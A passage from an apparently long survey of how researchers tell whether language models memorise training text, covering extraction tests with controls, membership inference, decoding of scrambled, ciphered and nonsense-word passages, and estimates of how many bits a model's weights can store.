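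Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024, after the data ends. OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings about a quarter as often for the controls as for the passages in its training data. It completed a 50-token ending for only one control, and that control turned out to contain older text.

They also devised a test that lets the researcher choose the false-positive rate in advance, meaning how often the test wrongly counts an excluded text as memorised. It calculates the probability that the model gives to each control's ending and to the ending of the text in question, called the candidate. It then works out

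p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (1 + number of controls).

If three of the 5,000 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 4/5,001, or about 0.08%. A researcher who has chosen a false-positive rate of 0.1% would count this candidate as memorised.

The guarantee comes from the candidate's rank among the controls. If the candidate was not in the training data and the controls are a fair match, its score is another draw from the same distribution as theirs, so it is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%, whatever the shape of that distribution. A test with a false-positive rate below 1/5,001 needs more than 5,000 controls.

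At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to pass, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the 0.1% that would pass by chance, the researchers found memorisation in 2.64% of the included 50-token endings but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Although the model is much less likely to write a long ending correctly, long endings reveal more memorisation because almost no control comes close to passing.

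The guarantee covers one text at a time, so testing 10,000 unseen texts at a 0.1% false-positive rate should produce about ten false positives. A text that fails the test may still have left a record in the model that this prompt doesn't bring out. Above all, the result depends on how well the controls match the candidate. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would be if the model had never seen it, the threshold is too low and the true false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. If the controls contain text from the training data, they raise the threshold and the test misses real cases of memorisation.

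A single book needs a different procedure, because its overlapping passages are not separate draws from a larger pool. As with *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author to set the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent novel in the same series, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Endings above the threshold covered 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. For *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data, only one ending exceeded the threshold.

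### Whether extraction is good evidence of memorisation

The retraining experiment seems to undermine extraction as evidence, because if a model can complete a text that researchers deleted from its training data, completing a text doesn't prove that it was there. Cooper and colleagues reject this conclusion, which they also attribute to a 2025 paper by Morris and colleagues, because neither group removed near-duplicates from the texts it treated as excluded. A model that learned the Sixth Amendment from a copy with one letter changed has still memorised the amendment. They also argue that extraction is only evidence relative to a procedure and a baseline, so the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit another that uses proper controls.

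The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues themselves found the near-duplicates, and they mainly criticised the use of shared n-grams to define whether a text is in the training data. Their results are compatible with the view that a model can complete a long, unpredictable text word for word only if it has trained on the text's content in some form.

### New and unpublished texts

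Researchers often can't find an unseen text that closely matches those in the training data, so they have to use whatever texts the model certainly hasn't seen. Success in decoding an unpublished text rules out recall, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model might have needed a memorised copy, or the text might have been harder than those in the training data.

In a small test reported in *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) gave ChatGPT ten tokens from a novel and measured how much its next ten overlapped with the original. As a baseline, they used a young novelist's unpublished draft, which scored 0.005. The lowest of four published novels scored 0.038. Part of the gap could reflect translation, because the novelist wrote in Chinese and the researchers used DeepL to translate the draft into English. They acknowledge that the result might not represent normal literature.

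Texts written after training ended are easier to find, but some of their wording may come from older texts, and sometimes no close match can exist. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing the existing ones with recent mysteries by other writers and acknowledging that the match is imperfect.

### Words that context cannot predict

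Another approach is to test a model on individual words it could hardly guess. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher et al., 2025) gives the example of two people who sit still "with our radar humming" when someone taps on the door. If "radar" were blanked out, a reader would have little reason to choose that word. A model that fills the blank correctly may have stored the sentence.

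To find such words, the researchers used BERT, an older model with only 110 million weights. They looked for words to which BERT gave a low probability, or for which it ranked many alternatives higher. They chose a small model because small models memorise less, so its probabilities should reflect the context and not a stored copy. Then they hid the words one at a time and asked a larger model to fill them in. They counted a passage as memorised if the larger model got at least two of them right. This method requires only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models that don't reveal probabilities.

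They tested it on passages from popular older books, which they presumed the models had memorised, and on passages from books published in 2023, after the models' training. The table gives precision, the share of passages counted as memorised that came from the older books. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Hidden character names | Hidden words that BERT ranked low | Continuing the passage |
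|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 82.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.8% | 64.4% | 53.2% |

Hidden words were clearly better evidence than continuations, probably in part because developers train commercial models not to recite long passages. But the hidden-word test still makes many mistakes. With hidden names, GPT-4 passed on 75.3% of the passages from older books, and its precision implies that it also passed on about 16% of those from 2023, which is 160 times the false-positive rate that Cooper and colleagues chose.

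One likely reason is that a word can be hard for BERT to predict but easy for GPT-4, which has learned far more about the world. Ravichander and colleagues tried to correct for this in some experiments by discarding words that other fairly small models could predict. In a test on articles from the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, this correction raised GPT-4's precision from 64.7% to 70% but lowered the share of articles identified from 44% to 14%.

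The comparison groups are also a poor match. The older books were popular and the 2023 books were new, so GPT-4 could have learned the older characters' names from reviews and plot summaries. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 did equally well on the words that BERT ranked low, many of which are not names. For the *Times* articles in the lawsuit, the researchers used CNN articles from 2023 as the excluded group, which differs in both date and publisher.

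### Guessing a missing name

Name-guessing tests make it especially easy to confuse knowledge of a book with recall of its wording. The model reads a passage that has one character's name hidden and contains no other names, and must supply the missing name. In an earlier study, which Zhang, Seminck and Amsili repeated with other models, people scored 0% on this task and GPT-4 averaged 6.81% across 571 English-language books.

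One of the passages comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. A character wants to visit someone but can't have the carriage, and "as she was no horsewoman, walking was her only alternative". A model that has read a plot summary may know that Elizabeth Bennet walks across the fields to see her sick sister, so it could give the right name without having stored this sentence.

Zhang, Seminck and Amsili found several other shortcuts. Words like "Muggles" identify a Harry Potter book even with the names removed, and so does Hagrid's distinctive way of speaking. Once a model has identified the book, it can guess the main character, who is the right answer 29.48% of the time. A model that recognised every book but remembered none of the sentences would score more than four times GPT-4's average by always giving the main character.

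ChatGPT's answers for J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion* suggest that it guessed in this way. The right answer was "Melkor" in eight passages, but ChatGPT never gave that name. It wrongly answered "Aragorn" four times. Aragorn is a leading character in *The Lord of the Rings*, so the model had evidently recognised Tolkien's world but not the passages.

Even real recall of a passage doesn't show that the model trained on the whole book. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili tracked OLMo 7B's scores on four books across 14 versions saved during training. Scores for two out-of-copyright novels rose sharply near the end, roughly when the model would have reached the collections of literature in its training data. For *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, the model got at least one name right early on and its score changed only gradually. The researchers suggest that it was learning from quotations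 and excerpts scattered across the web. This remains a hypothesis because they couldn't match the saved versions to exact parts of the training data, but it is plausible for any book that people often quote.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's response to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. The strongest methods involve training extra models with and without the text, much as Zhang and colleagues did. Methods that use only the finished model need less computation and rely on signs such as unusually high probabilities. Min-K% Prob, for example, averages the probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain more tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

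Methods that need little compute looked promising at first, largely because researchers tested them on badly matched texts. Researchers often used older articles as the included group and articles from after the model's training as the excluded group. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that anyone can separate such groups without the model, by checking whether a text dates from before or after 2023. Small differences in how researchers collected the two groups can have the same effect. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, tested six datasets with a simple program that used only which words each text contained, and found strong differences between the groups in all six.

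When researchers remove these differences, most of the methods' apparent success disappears. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) used random subsets of the Pile, a large open training dataset, so that included and excluded texts came from the same sources and periods. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random included text higher than a random excluded one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and one method's results ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the subset. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) ran thousands of experiments for each method and found that most methods did not do significantly better than simple baselines. However, some individual texts stood out clearly, and the methods worked better on long texts and larger models.

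*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for the weak results. Models often train on each document only once, among a huge number of others, so a single document may leave little trace. Texts in the training data also share many n-grams with texts left out of it, which blurs the line between the two groups. A better method might detect fainter traces, but it would still have little to distinguish texts that are nearly identical.

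*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods can still work if researchers combine evidence from many documents. A method that is right 52% of the time is almost useless on a single paragraph, but over 10,000 independent paragraphs it would give about 5,200 right answers, while guessing would very rarely give more than 5,150. A publisher could use this to find out whether a developer had trained a model on its archive, but it would not settle whether the model recalled or predicted any one passage.

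## Texts seen in training compared with texts kept out

Lupyan and Yang also tested nonsense-word passages in matched pairs. One text in each pair was probably in the model's training data, and the other was excluded from it as a control. The model decoded the included texts slightly better on average, but it also decoded some of the excluded ones very well. This is the most direct evidence available that a model can decode such a passage without having seen the original. However, there were only nine pairs, and the texts in each pair also differed in ways other than whether the model had trained on them.

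### Nine pairs of passages

Each pair consisted of a passage from an online source, such as Wikipedia or Project Gutenberg, and an unpublished student essay on the same topic. Lupyan and Yang matched the two texts closely for length, variety of vocabulary and content. The passages ran from 223 to 548 tokens. In one pair, the essay discussed Vera Brittain's memoir *Testament of Youth* and the First World War's effect on gender politics, and the other passage came from the memoir's Wikipedia page.

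The translations of the included passages had an average similarity of 0.69 to the originals, compared with 0.61 for the essays. The essays' average was slightly higher than the 0.59 for the 150 passages in the main experiment, although some of those passages came from famous novels. Some essays scored far higher than the online passages on the same topics.

Lupyan and Yang report that the difference between 0.69 and 0.61 was not reliable (t = 0.11, p = 0.75), but these figures are inconsistent. The t statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if inclusion has no effect. With nine pairs, a t of 0.11 gives a p of about 0.9, while a p of 0.75 requires a t of about 0.33. The square of 0.33 is 0.11, so the reported value may be t squared, mislabelled as t. The May 2026 version has the same figures.

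Even a t of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the averages. To produce it, the nine differences would need a standard deviation of about 0.7, so nearly every pair would have to contain one near-perfect translation and one complete failure. The test may have controlled for other variables that the paper doesn't mention.

The conclusion probably still holds. In one comparison, the student essay scored 0.92 and the Wikipedia passage 0.54. If this is one of the nine pairs, as it appears to be, the differences must have a standard deviation of at least 0.17. A simple paired test on the reported averages would then give a t of at most about 1.4 and a p of at least about 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

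But a difference that is not statistically reliable can still be real. On the same assumption, a 95% interval for the true advantage of included texts would be at least as wide as −0.05 to 0.21. An advantage of 0.2 would be very large here, since the average translation in the main experiment scored only 0.16 more than an unrelated passage. The result also depends heavily on one pair, which favoured the essay by 0.38. Without it, the included passages would be ahead by about 0.14 on average. The nine pairs are therefore good evidence that a model can decode an excluded text, but they provide very little information about how much inclusion helps.

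### Other differences within the pairs

An essay and an encyclopedia article on the same topic can differ greatly in style. Wikipedia articles tend to contain many names, dates and technical nouns, and nouns were among the hardest words for the models to recover. Across the 150 passages, Lupyan and Yang found that translations were better when function words made up a larger share of the original, even after they allowed for genre. An increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with an increase of about 0.07 in similarity, nearly as large as the difference between the two groups of paired texts. If the student essays contained more function words, this difference in style would have hidden part of any benefit from including a text in the training data.

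It is also uncertain what GPT-5.1, the OpenAI reasoning model used in the analysis, had memorised. OpenAI probably trained it on Wikipedia, but outsiders can't check whether the data contained a particular version of a particular article. Even if it did, the model may not have memorised the article. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages that were certainly in its training data, and could extract exact endings for only 1.42% of them. GPT-5.1 may therefore be unable to recall most of the Wikipedia passages it trained on, in which case the comparison measures the effect of including a text in training but not of memorising it.

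A different measure might also have changed which text in a pair scored higher. After each translation, Lupyan and Yang asked the model for a one-word translation of every nonsense word and scored those separately. The word scores and the passage scores correlated at only 0.43 for screenplays, 0.52 for speech and 0.56 for fiction. A translation can convey what a passage is about while getting many individual words wrong.

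### The essay about Chow Mo-wan

The model supplied the surname Chow for the essay that scored 0.92. Chow Mo-wan is a character in Wong Kar-wai's *In the Mood for Love*, which critics and film students have written about extensively. The model had never seen the essay, but its training data very likely contained descriptions of the film's plot.

It isn't clear whether the model recognised the film. The opening sentence of the translation refers to a "story" where the student wrote "film", and it gives only the character's surname. The nonsense version kept the hyphen in the name, "Wourge Phrear-gwurr", and a short name followed by a hyphenated one would suit a Chinese name. The name's form and the detail of a couple moving into an apartment may have been enough for the model to identify the film. Alternatively, it may have guessed a common Chinese surname and happened to be right.

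The exact wording was harder to recover. The model wrote "wife" for "spouse" and left out that the apartment was "downtown". These changes hardly affect the meaning, so a translation can score 0.92 without being an exact copy.

A better baseline than 0.43 would help to interpret the 0.92. The 0.43 comes from unrelated passages, and two independent descriptions of the same film would presumably be much more similar. To measure how much the model recovered from the essay itself, a researcher could ask it to write about the film from the title alone and score the result against the essay. If that text scored 0.8, for example, most of the 0.92 would reflect knowledge of the film.

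The same check would be useful for the other essays, since other people have usually written about their subjects too. The Reddit post about Dutch bacon is a stricter test because it describes a personal experience. The model recovered the post's sequence of events but got the food wrong.

### Complete recovery

According to Lupyan and Yang, models recovered a passage perfectly only if it was in their training data. In the main set of 150, this happened once, with *Great Expectations*, which scored 0.99. The model turned "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz" into "My father's family name being Pirrip". The repeated word "frurg" could have helped it recover "name", but the random string "Strizz" gives no clue to "Pirrip". The model must have learned the surname from the novel or other texts that mention it.

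The study has too few cases to establish the rule statistically. Lupyan and Yang could not guarantee that any of the 150 passages was missing from the training data, so the nine student essays are the study's only confirmed excluded texts. A model recovered none of the essays perfectly, but it recovered only one of the 150 passages perfectly. At that rate, it would recover none of nine texts perfectly about 94% of the time.

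The nine pairs themselves add little evidence. There too, the model perfectly recovered passages only from the included group, but with nine texts in each group this could easily be chance. If the model had perfectly recovered three of the 18 passages and inclusion made no difference, all three would be included texts about one time in ten.

The better argument for the rule is that a weak clue can be enough for a model to identify a passage it has stored, but not enough for it to choose the author's word over every synonym in a passage kept out of training. In an excluded passage of 100 or more content words, the model would almost certainly choose a different word from the author at least once. A short excluded text made of stock phrases could be an exception.

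Even a famous text that was in the training data may not be fully recovered. The best-translated screenplay, for the Hollywood film *Space Cowboys*, was in the training data but scored only 0.70, far below the unpublished essay about Chow Mo-wan. We would expect this if the model had a detailed record of Dickens's opening but only a partial one of the screenplay.

### Scrambled letters

A model can recover an excluded text almost exactly if the damaged version preserves enough information. Cao, Kojima and colleagues tested this in *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) by scrambling the letters within each word of recent news sentences. "A Gerber baby formula was distributed to stores" became "A reGebr byba ulfaorm wsa titbudiserd ot soetsr". The word order and numerals did not change.

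The researchers used 418 sentences from a news quiz, dated between 17 March and 4 August 2023. They tested a version of GPT-4 released on 14 March, so the model could not have trained on the quiz sentences. They measured the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of these edits that the model removes:

recovery rate = 1 − (edits between the original and the model's answer) ÷ (edits between the original and the scrambled sentence).

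The scrambled sentences were on average about 135 edits away from the originals. GPT-4 reduced this to about 5.5 without seeing any examples of the task, a recovery rate of 95.9%. The rate was 77.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 18.6% for an older OpenAI model. The open models of the time, including Llama 2 70B, produced answers further from the originals than the scrambled sentences were.

One of the sentences reported that Jon Rahm had won the 2023 Masters golf tournament. The tournament took place after GPT-4's release, so the model had no stored record of the sentence or the result. It still restored the whole sentence correctly, including the golfer's name.

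This was possible because scrambling keeps every letter. The letters of "stores" can be arranged in 360 ways, but only a few are English words, such as "sorest" and "tosser", and only "stores" itself makes sense after "distributed to". A nonsense word that replaces "stores" keeps at most its plural ending, so the model has to choose between "stores", "shops", "retailers" and many other words.

Cao and colleagues also had the models answer multiple-choice questions about scrambled passages. GPT-4 answered 97.7% correctly with normal text and 93.4% with fully scrambled text. As a control, they replaced the original letters with random ones, which left almost no usable information in the passage. GPT-4 still answered 62.1% correctly, while guessing among four options would give about 25%. Some of the right answers must therefore have come from general knowledge or from the wording of the questions,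 even though the passages were recent news.

A model can learn to unscramble text from material unrelated to the test. The researchers gave Llama 2 13B further training on simple Wikipedia articles, with 30% of the longer words scrambled in 60% of the samples. Before this, the model's attempts to restore fully scrambled news sentences had made them worse. Afterwards, its answers were closer to the originals than the scrambled versions were, and it outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model. Further training on unscrambled articles did not have this effect, so the model must have learned a general skill rather than memorised the test sentences.

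### Shift ciphers and likely sentences

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". How well a language model decodes such a text depends a great deal on whether the original is a likely sentence, even though the method and the coded text determine the original completely.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, took 100 ordinary sentences from news articles published in June 2023. They replaced some words in each sentence with unusual ones of the same length to make a less likely version, then shuffled most of that version's words to make a very unlikely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from rot-13 without error, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

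The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an original text after seeing the coded version:

P(original | code) ∝ P(code | original) × P(original).

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate fits the code, and the second measures how likely the candidate was before the code is considered. For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every candidate except the right one, so the second makes no difference. If a model can't determine exactly how the letters correspond, several candidates remain possible, and the second term gives the likeliest sentence an advantage.

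One test sentence was a question about whether people were building "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose, using invented figures, that the model rated "owl" four times as likely as "own" from the coded letters alone, but "own" 1,000 times as likely from the rest of the sentence. Together, these estimates would favour "own" by 250 to 1, even though the model had decoded the letters fairly well. Similar errors turned "otters" into "others" and a "beige" responsibility into a "big" one.

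When the model could hardly decode a text, it sometimes wrote a famous quotation instead. With a shift of 10, which is rare online, its answers were on average 68.4 edits from the originals, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Given a coded sentence about a university professor, it recalled the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a tester had encoded that speech, the model would have seemed to decode it perfectly.

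Comparisons between famous texts included in training and ordinary texts kept out are hard to interpret. A model may do better on the famous texts because it tends to produce them when it is unsure, and it may do better on some excluded texts because they resemble common sentences. McCoy and colleagues chose sentences from recent news so that the models were unlikely to have trained on them, but they point out that earlier exposure would not have undermined their conclusion, because the sentences were meant to be examples of likely text.

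Later models decoded much more accurately but showed the same tendency. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) found that GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with a standard prompt and averaged 32% when prompted to decode letter by letter. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It also wrote more reasoning for the unlikely ones, which suggests that they were harder for it. Both models are old as of 2026, so these scores don't show how well current models decode.

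Testers can rule out recall by encoding meaningless strings. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example "udnler coptzh", encoded with a shift of 3. The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second string correctly but turned the first into an English word. The model can't have remembered a sentence containing these strings, but its knowledge of English vocabulary may still have affected the answer.

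### Ciphers that the model never saw

A model may have seen examples of all 25 keys for a shift cipher, but a letter-substitution cipher has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a network with 85 million weights to solve letter-substitution ciphers without the key. They encoded each of about 500,000 quotations with a random cipher, leaving the spaces and punctuation unchanged, and kept 2.5% of the quotations out of training for the tests.

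The researchers varied how many different ciphers each network saw in training but kept the total amount of training the same. Networks trained on 1,000 ciphers or fewer learned to decode those ciphers but did not reliably solve new ones. Networks trained on 1,500 solved new ones almost perfectly. Those 1,500 are only about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible ciphers, so the networks must have learned a general method. Training error fell faster in the networks that failed than in those that succeeded, which suggests that the failed networks had memorised their ciphers.

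The main version of the network got 1.09% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. It often made five or more errors in texts shorter than 30 characters, which fits Shannon's estimate of the minimum length for a unique solution. By about 75 characters, more than 90% of its answers had at most one error.

Shen and Smith also examined the network's provisional answers at each layer. The early layers mostly got the frequencies of individual letters right, and the later layers assembled letters into words. People often solve these puzzles similarly, starting with common letters and then looking for words that fit.

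The result is strong evidence of generalisation to new ciphers, but slightly weaker evidence of generalisation to new texts. Collections of quotations often contain several versions of the same saying, so a random split could put one version in the training data and another in the test set. The network is also a specialised solver that averages its information about every occurrence of a coded letter, so it must decode that letter the same way each time. Shen and Smith report that general language models often decode the same letter inconsistently and invent text.

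### Galen with and without a published translation

A model might translate a Greek text well because it knows Greek, or because it has memorised an existing English translation. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested this with two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. *On Mixtures*, which explains a theory of bodily qualities, has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a collection of recipes for medicines, had never been translated into English.

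The researchers took ten passages of about 215 words from each work and had three models translate them: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specialists scored the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced them. Each translation started with 100 points and lost some for every error, in proportion to the length of the passage. The formula is

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ number of words.

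A single critical error in a 215-word passage therefore costs nearly 12 points.

The average score was 95.2 for *On Mixtures*, which has a published translation, and 79.9 for the untranslated work. Two of the ten drug passages caused most of this difference, so it probably overstates the benefit of having a published translation. Both passages were extremely dense with technical terms, and the models failed badly on them. The other eight scored within four points of *On Mixtures*, so the two difficult passages must have averaged about 35 or less.

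Zainaldin and colleagues found that the rarity of a passage's terms predicted failure, with a correlation of −0.97. Two extreme passages can produce much of a correlation like this, so it doesn't establish that rarity matters as much among ordinary passages. But rarity is a plausible explanation, because historians still can't identify some of Galen's ingredients with confidence, and a model that has rarely seen a drug's name has few facts to work from.

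The good results on the other eight passages are evidence that the models could translate Galen without an English version to recall, but they don't rule out some benefit from having one. The two works differ in subject and vocabulary, and the available Greek edition of the drug book dates from 1827 and contains errors. The models may have seen the Greek text of both works. The drug book had no published English translation, although the models could have learned many of its terms from other translations of ancient medicine.

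These scores measure accuracy of meaning, so they can't be compared directly with measures of exact recovery. Two scholars can translate the same Greek sentence correctly in different words. A model that reproduced one scholar's exact English wording would provide much better evidence of recall than one that translated the sentence well in other words.

### Disguised puzzles and unfinished problems

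Another approach is to disguise familiar problems. *LingOly-TOO* (2026) uses puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. It changes the spelling of the language but keeps the patterns needed to find the answer. Models do worse on the disguised puzzles, which suggests that knowledge of the languages or of the published puzzles helps them with the originals. The new spellings may also make the puzzles harder, because they change how software divides the words into tokens.

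Truncated problems provide more specific evidence of recall. In 2025, Wu and colleagues gave open models from the Qwen family the beginnings of problems from mathematics benchmarks. The models could complete problems from an old benchmark but not from a newer one. The end of a problem often contains numbers and conditions that its beginning doesn't determine, so a model that writes them correctly has probably stored the problem. The newer problems are only an approximate control, since they may also be less predictable in style.

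A model that has memorised a maths benchmark problem may have memorised its answer too, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model worked it out. The model may still be able to solve the problem, and its results on new problems are better evidence of its mathematical ability.

### The results side by side

The table lists what each comparison found for material included in the training data and material kept out of it. Some experiments had no included group. The scores use different scales, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

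| Task | Included | Excluded | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense-word passages, nine pairs | Average similarity 0.69 | Average similarity 0.61 | The model may have known the essays' subjects, and the paired texts differed in style |
| Scrambled news sentences, GPT-4 | No included group | 95.9% of edits removed | Every letter of the original survives, so the task is easier than decoding nonsense words |
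| Rot-13 sentences, GPT-4 | No included group | 51% of likely sentences and 13% of very unlikely ones decoded exactly | Likely sentences resemble text in the training data |
| Letter-substitution ciphers, specialised network | Low error on training ciphers, even when it failed on new ones | 1.09% of characters wrong in short texts, 0.06% in long ones | Versions of the same quotation may appear in both training and test data |
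| Galen's Greek, three models | 95.2 out of 100 for the work with English translations | 79.9 for the work without one | The untranslated work has much rarer terms |
| Linguistics puzzles | Higher scores with the original spelling | Lower scores with disguised spelling | Unusual spelling may make the puzzles harder |
| Truncated mathematics problems, Qwen | Completed problems from an old benchmark | Could not complete problems from a newer one | The newer problems may be less predictable |

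## What model size, repetition and reasoning change

The training data of a large language model contain far more information than its weights can hold, so the model cannot store most of its training texts whole. Whether it stores a text depends heavily on how often the text occurs in the data, and larger models store more texts. The clearest known difference in the ability to decode unseen texts is between reasoning models and other models, but the two groups also differ in size and training.

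### How many bits a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by comparing a model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. The "unintended memorization" of a text x is the number of bits that the model saves over the reference:

mem(x) = log₂ max(p_model(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x).

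In the invented "Call me Ishmael" example, the model trained on *Moby-Dick* has memorised 12 bits of the phrase if the reference is the model trained without the book. A model scores zero on any text it predicts no better than the reference does, even if it predicts that text well.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can memorise in total by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 options. Each token contains exactly 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorising them. The researchers increased the size of the dataset until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

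The most a model could memorise was roughly proportional to its number of weights. Doubling the memory used to store each weight, from 16 bits to 32, raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits memorised per weight. Morris and colleagues summarise this as about 3.6. Their model with 6.9 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 of the random sequences.

The models needed a lot of repetition to reach the ceiling. They trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so a model trained on eight million sequences processed each one about 256 times. Even then, one such model had stored only a little over half of what it could hold. The 3.6 bits therefore measure capacity, and a model trained on most texts only once may use much less of it to memorise them.

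Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. The Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues tested needed about 3.7 bits per token, even with the help of a much larger model's knowledge. At that rate, the 8-billion-weight model could store fewer than 8 billion tokens, about one in every 1,900 it trained on, with no room left for anything else.

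This estimate is rough because the largest model in the random-sequence experiments had 20 million weights, and the calculation assumes the same ratio holds for a model 400 times larger. In an earlier study of stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the model could store only a small fraction of its training data.

### When the training data outgrow the model

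Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, again in 64-token sequences, after removing exact duplicates. As the information in the dataset approached a model's capacity, the model's predictions for new text got worse. They improved rapidly once the data exceeded that capacity. Researchers call this pattern double descent. It may arise because a model without room to store each text separately has to learn general patterns that the texts share.

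Extraction followed the same pattern. With very small datasets, the models could complete every training sequence exactly from its first 32 tokens. The rate fell as the datasets grew, until it nearly matched the rate for 10,000 sequences that the models had never seen. The rate didn't reach zero, because some 32-token endings are easy to predict. Morris and colleagues therefore attribute all the successful extraction from their largest deduplicated datasets to generalisation. If Cooper and colleagues are right about the remaining near-duplicates, some of that extraction was still recall.

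A text can be identifiable as training data even when it cannot be extracted. In some cases, the researchers could tell training sequences from new ones almost perfectly by the probabilities the model gave them, although they could not extract any. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 171 million sequences instead of 19 million, its capacity fell from about 297 bits per sequence to about 33. Their accuracy score for identifying training sequences fell from 0.96 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 8-billion-weight model has room for only 0.12 bits per 64-token stretch of its training data, so for an average stretch there is almost nothing to detect.

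### Why there is still room for a popular novel

A model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly among its training texts, so Llama 3.1 70B could write out the first Harry Potter novel even if large models have almost no room for the average text. At 3.7 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 370,000 bits, and a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 680,000 times that. The nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would fit into less than a third of its capacity if they were all that length, so lack of space alone doesn't explain why the model recalls so little of most of them.

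The number of copies is a better explanation. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their finding applies to text that typically occurs once. The book studies found recall mostly in famous books that have been copied many times.

Their definition would also be awkward to apply to a famous book. For web text, their reference was a model trained on a larger dataset that included all of the tested model's training data. If both models had memorised the opening of a bestseller, the formula would give little or no unintended memorisation, and the passage would count as generalisation. Counterfactual memorisation has the same weakness when other copies of a text stay in the training data.

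### Repetition matters relative to the rest of the data

In 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reported that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the training data contains more copies of the text, and when the prompt is longer. The effect of copies was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling added about the same amount. But texts that occur often on the web, such as licences, menus and famous quotations, also tend to differ from rare ones in other ways, and some are easy to predict anyway.

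Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in the Hubble models by choosing the number of copies of each text at random. Given the same number of copies, the models with eight billion weights memorised more than those with one billion, and their memorisation was measurable after fewer copies.

Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies in the larger set. A text's share of the training data therefore seems to matter more than its number of copies. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 2,400 among 15 trillion. Two dataset sizes aren't enough to establish this, but the calculation suggests why models trained on the largest datasets memorise so few books in detail.

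Results from the Hubble models also support the view that popular books are easier to extract mainly because their text occurs more often in the training data. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular Project Gutenberg books, judged by download counts, into the models' training data. When the number of inserted copies was equal, the smaller models showed no noticeable difference in memorisation between the two groups, and the larger models showed only a slight one. Wei and colleagues had expected the models to memorise the popular books better, because the rest of the training data would discuss those books more.

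How many copies of a passage a model must be trained on to memorise it depends on what counts as memorisation. When the training data contained four copies of a Wikipedia passage, a larger Hubble model gave that passage a significantly higher probability than passages it had not been trained on. The test for word-for-word reproduction detected no difference until there were 16 copies.

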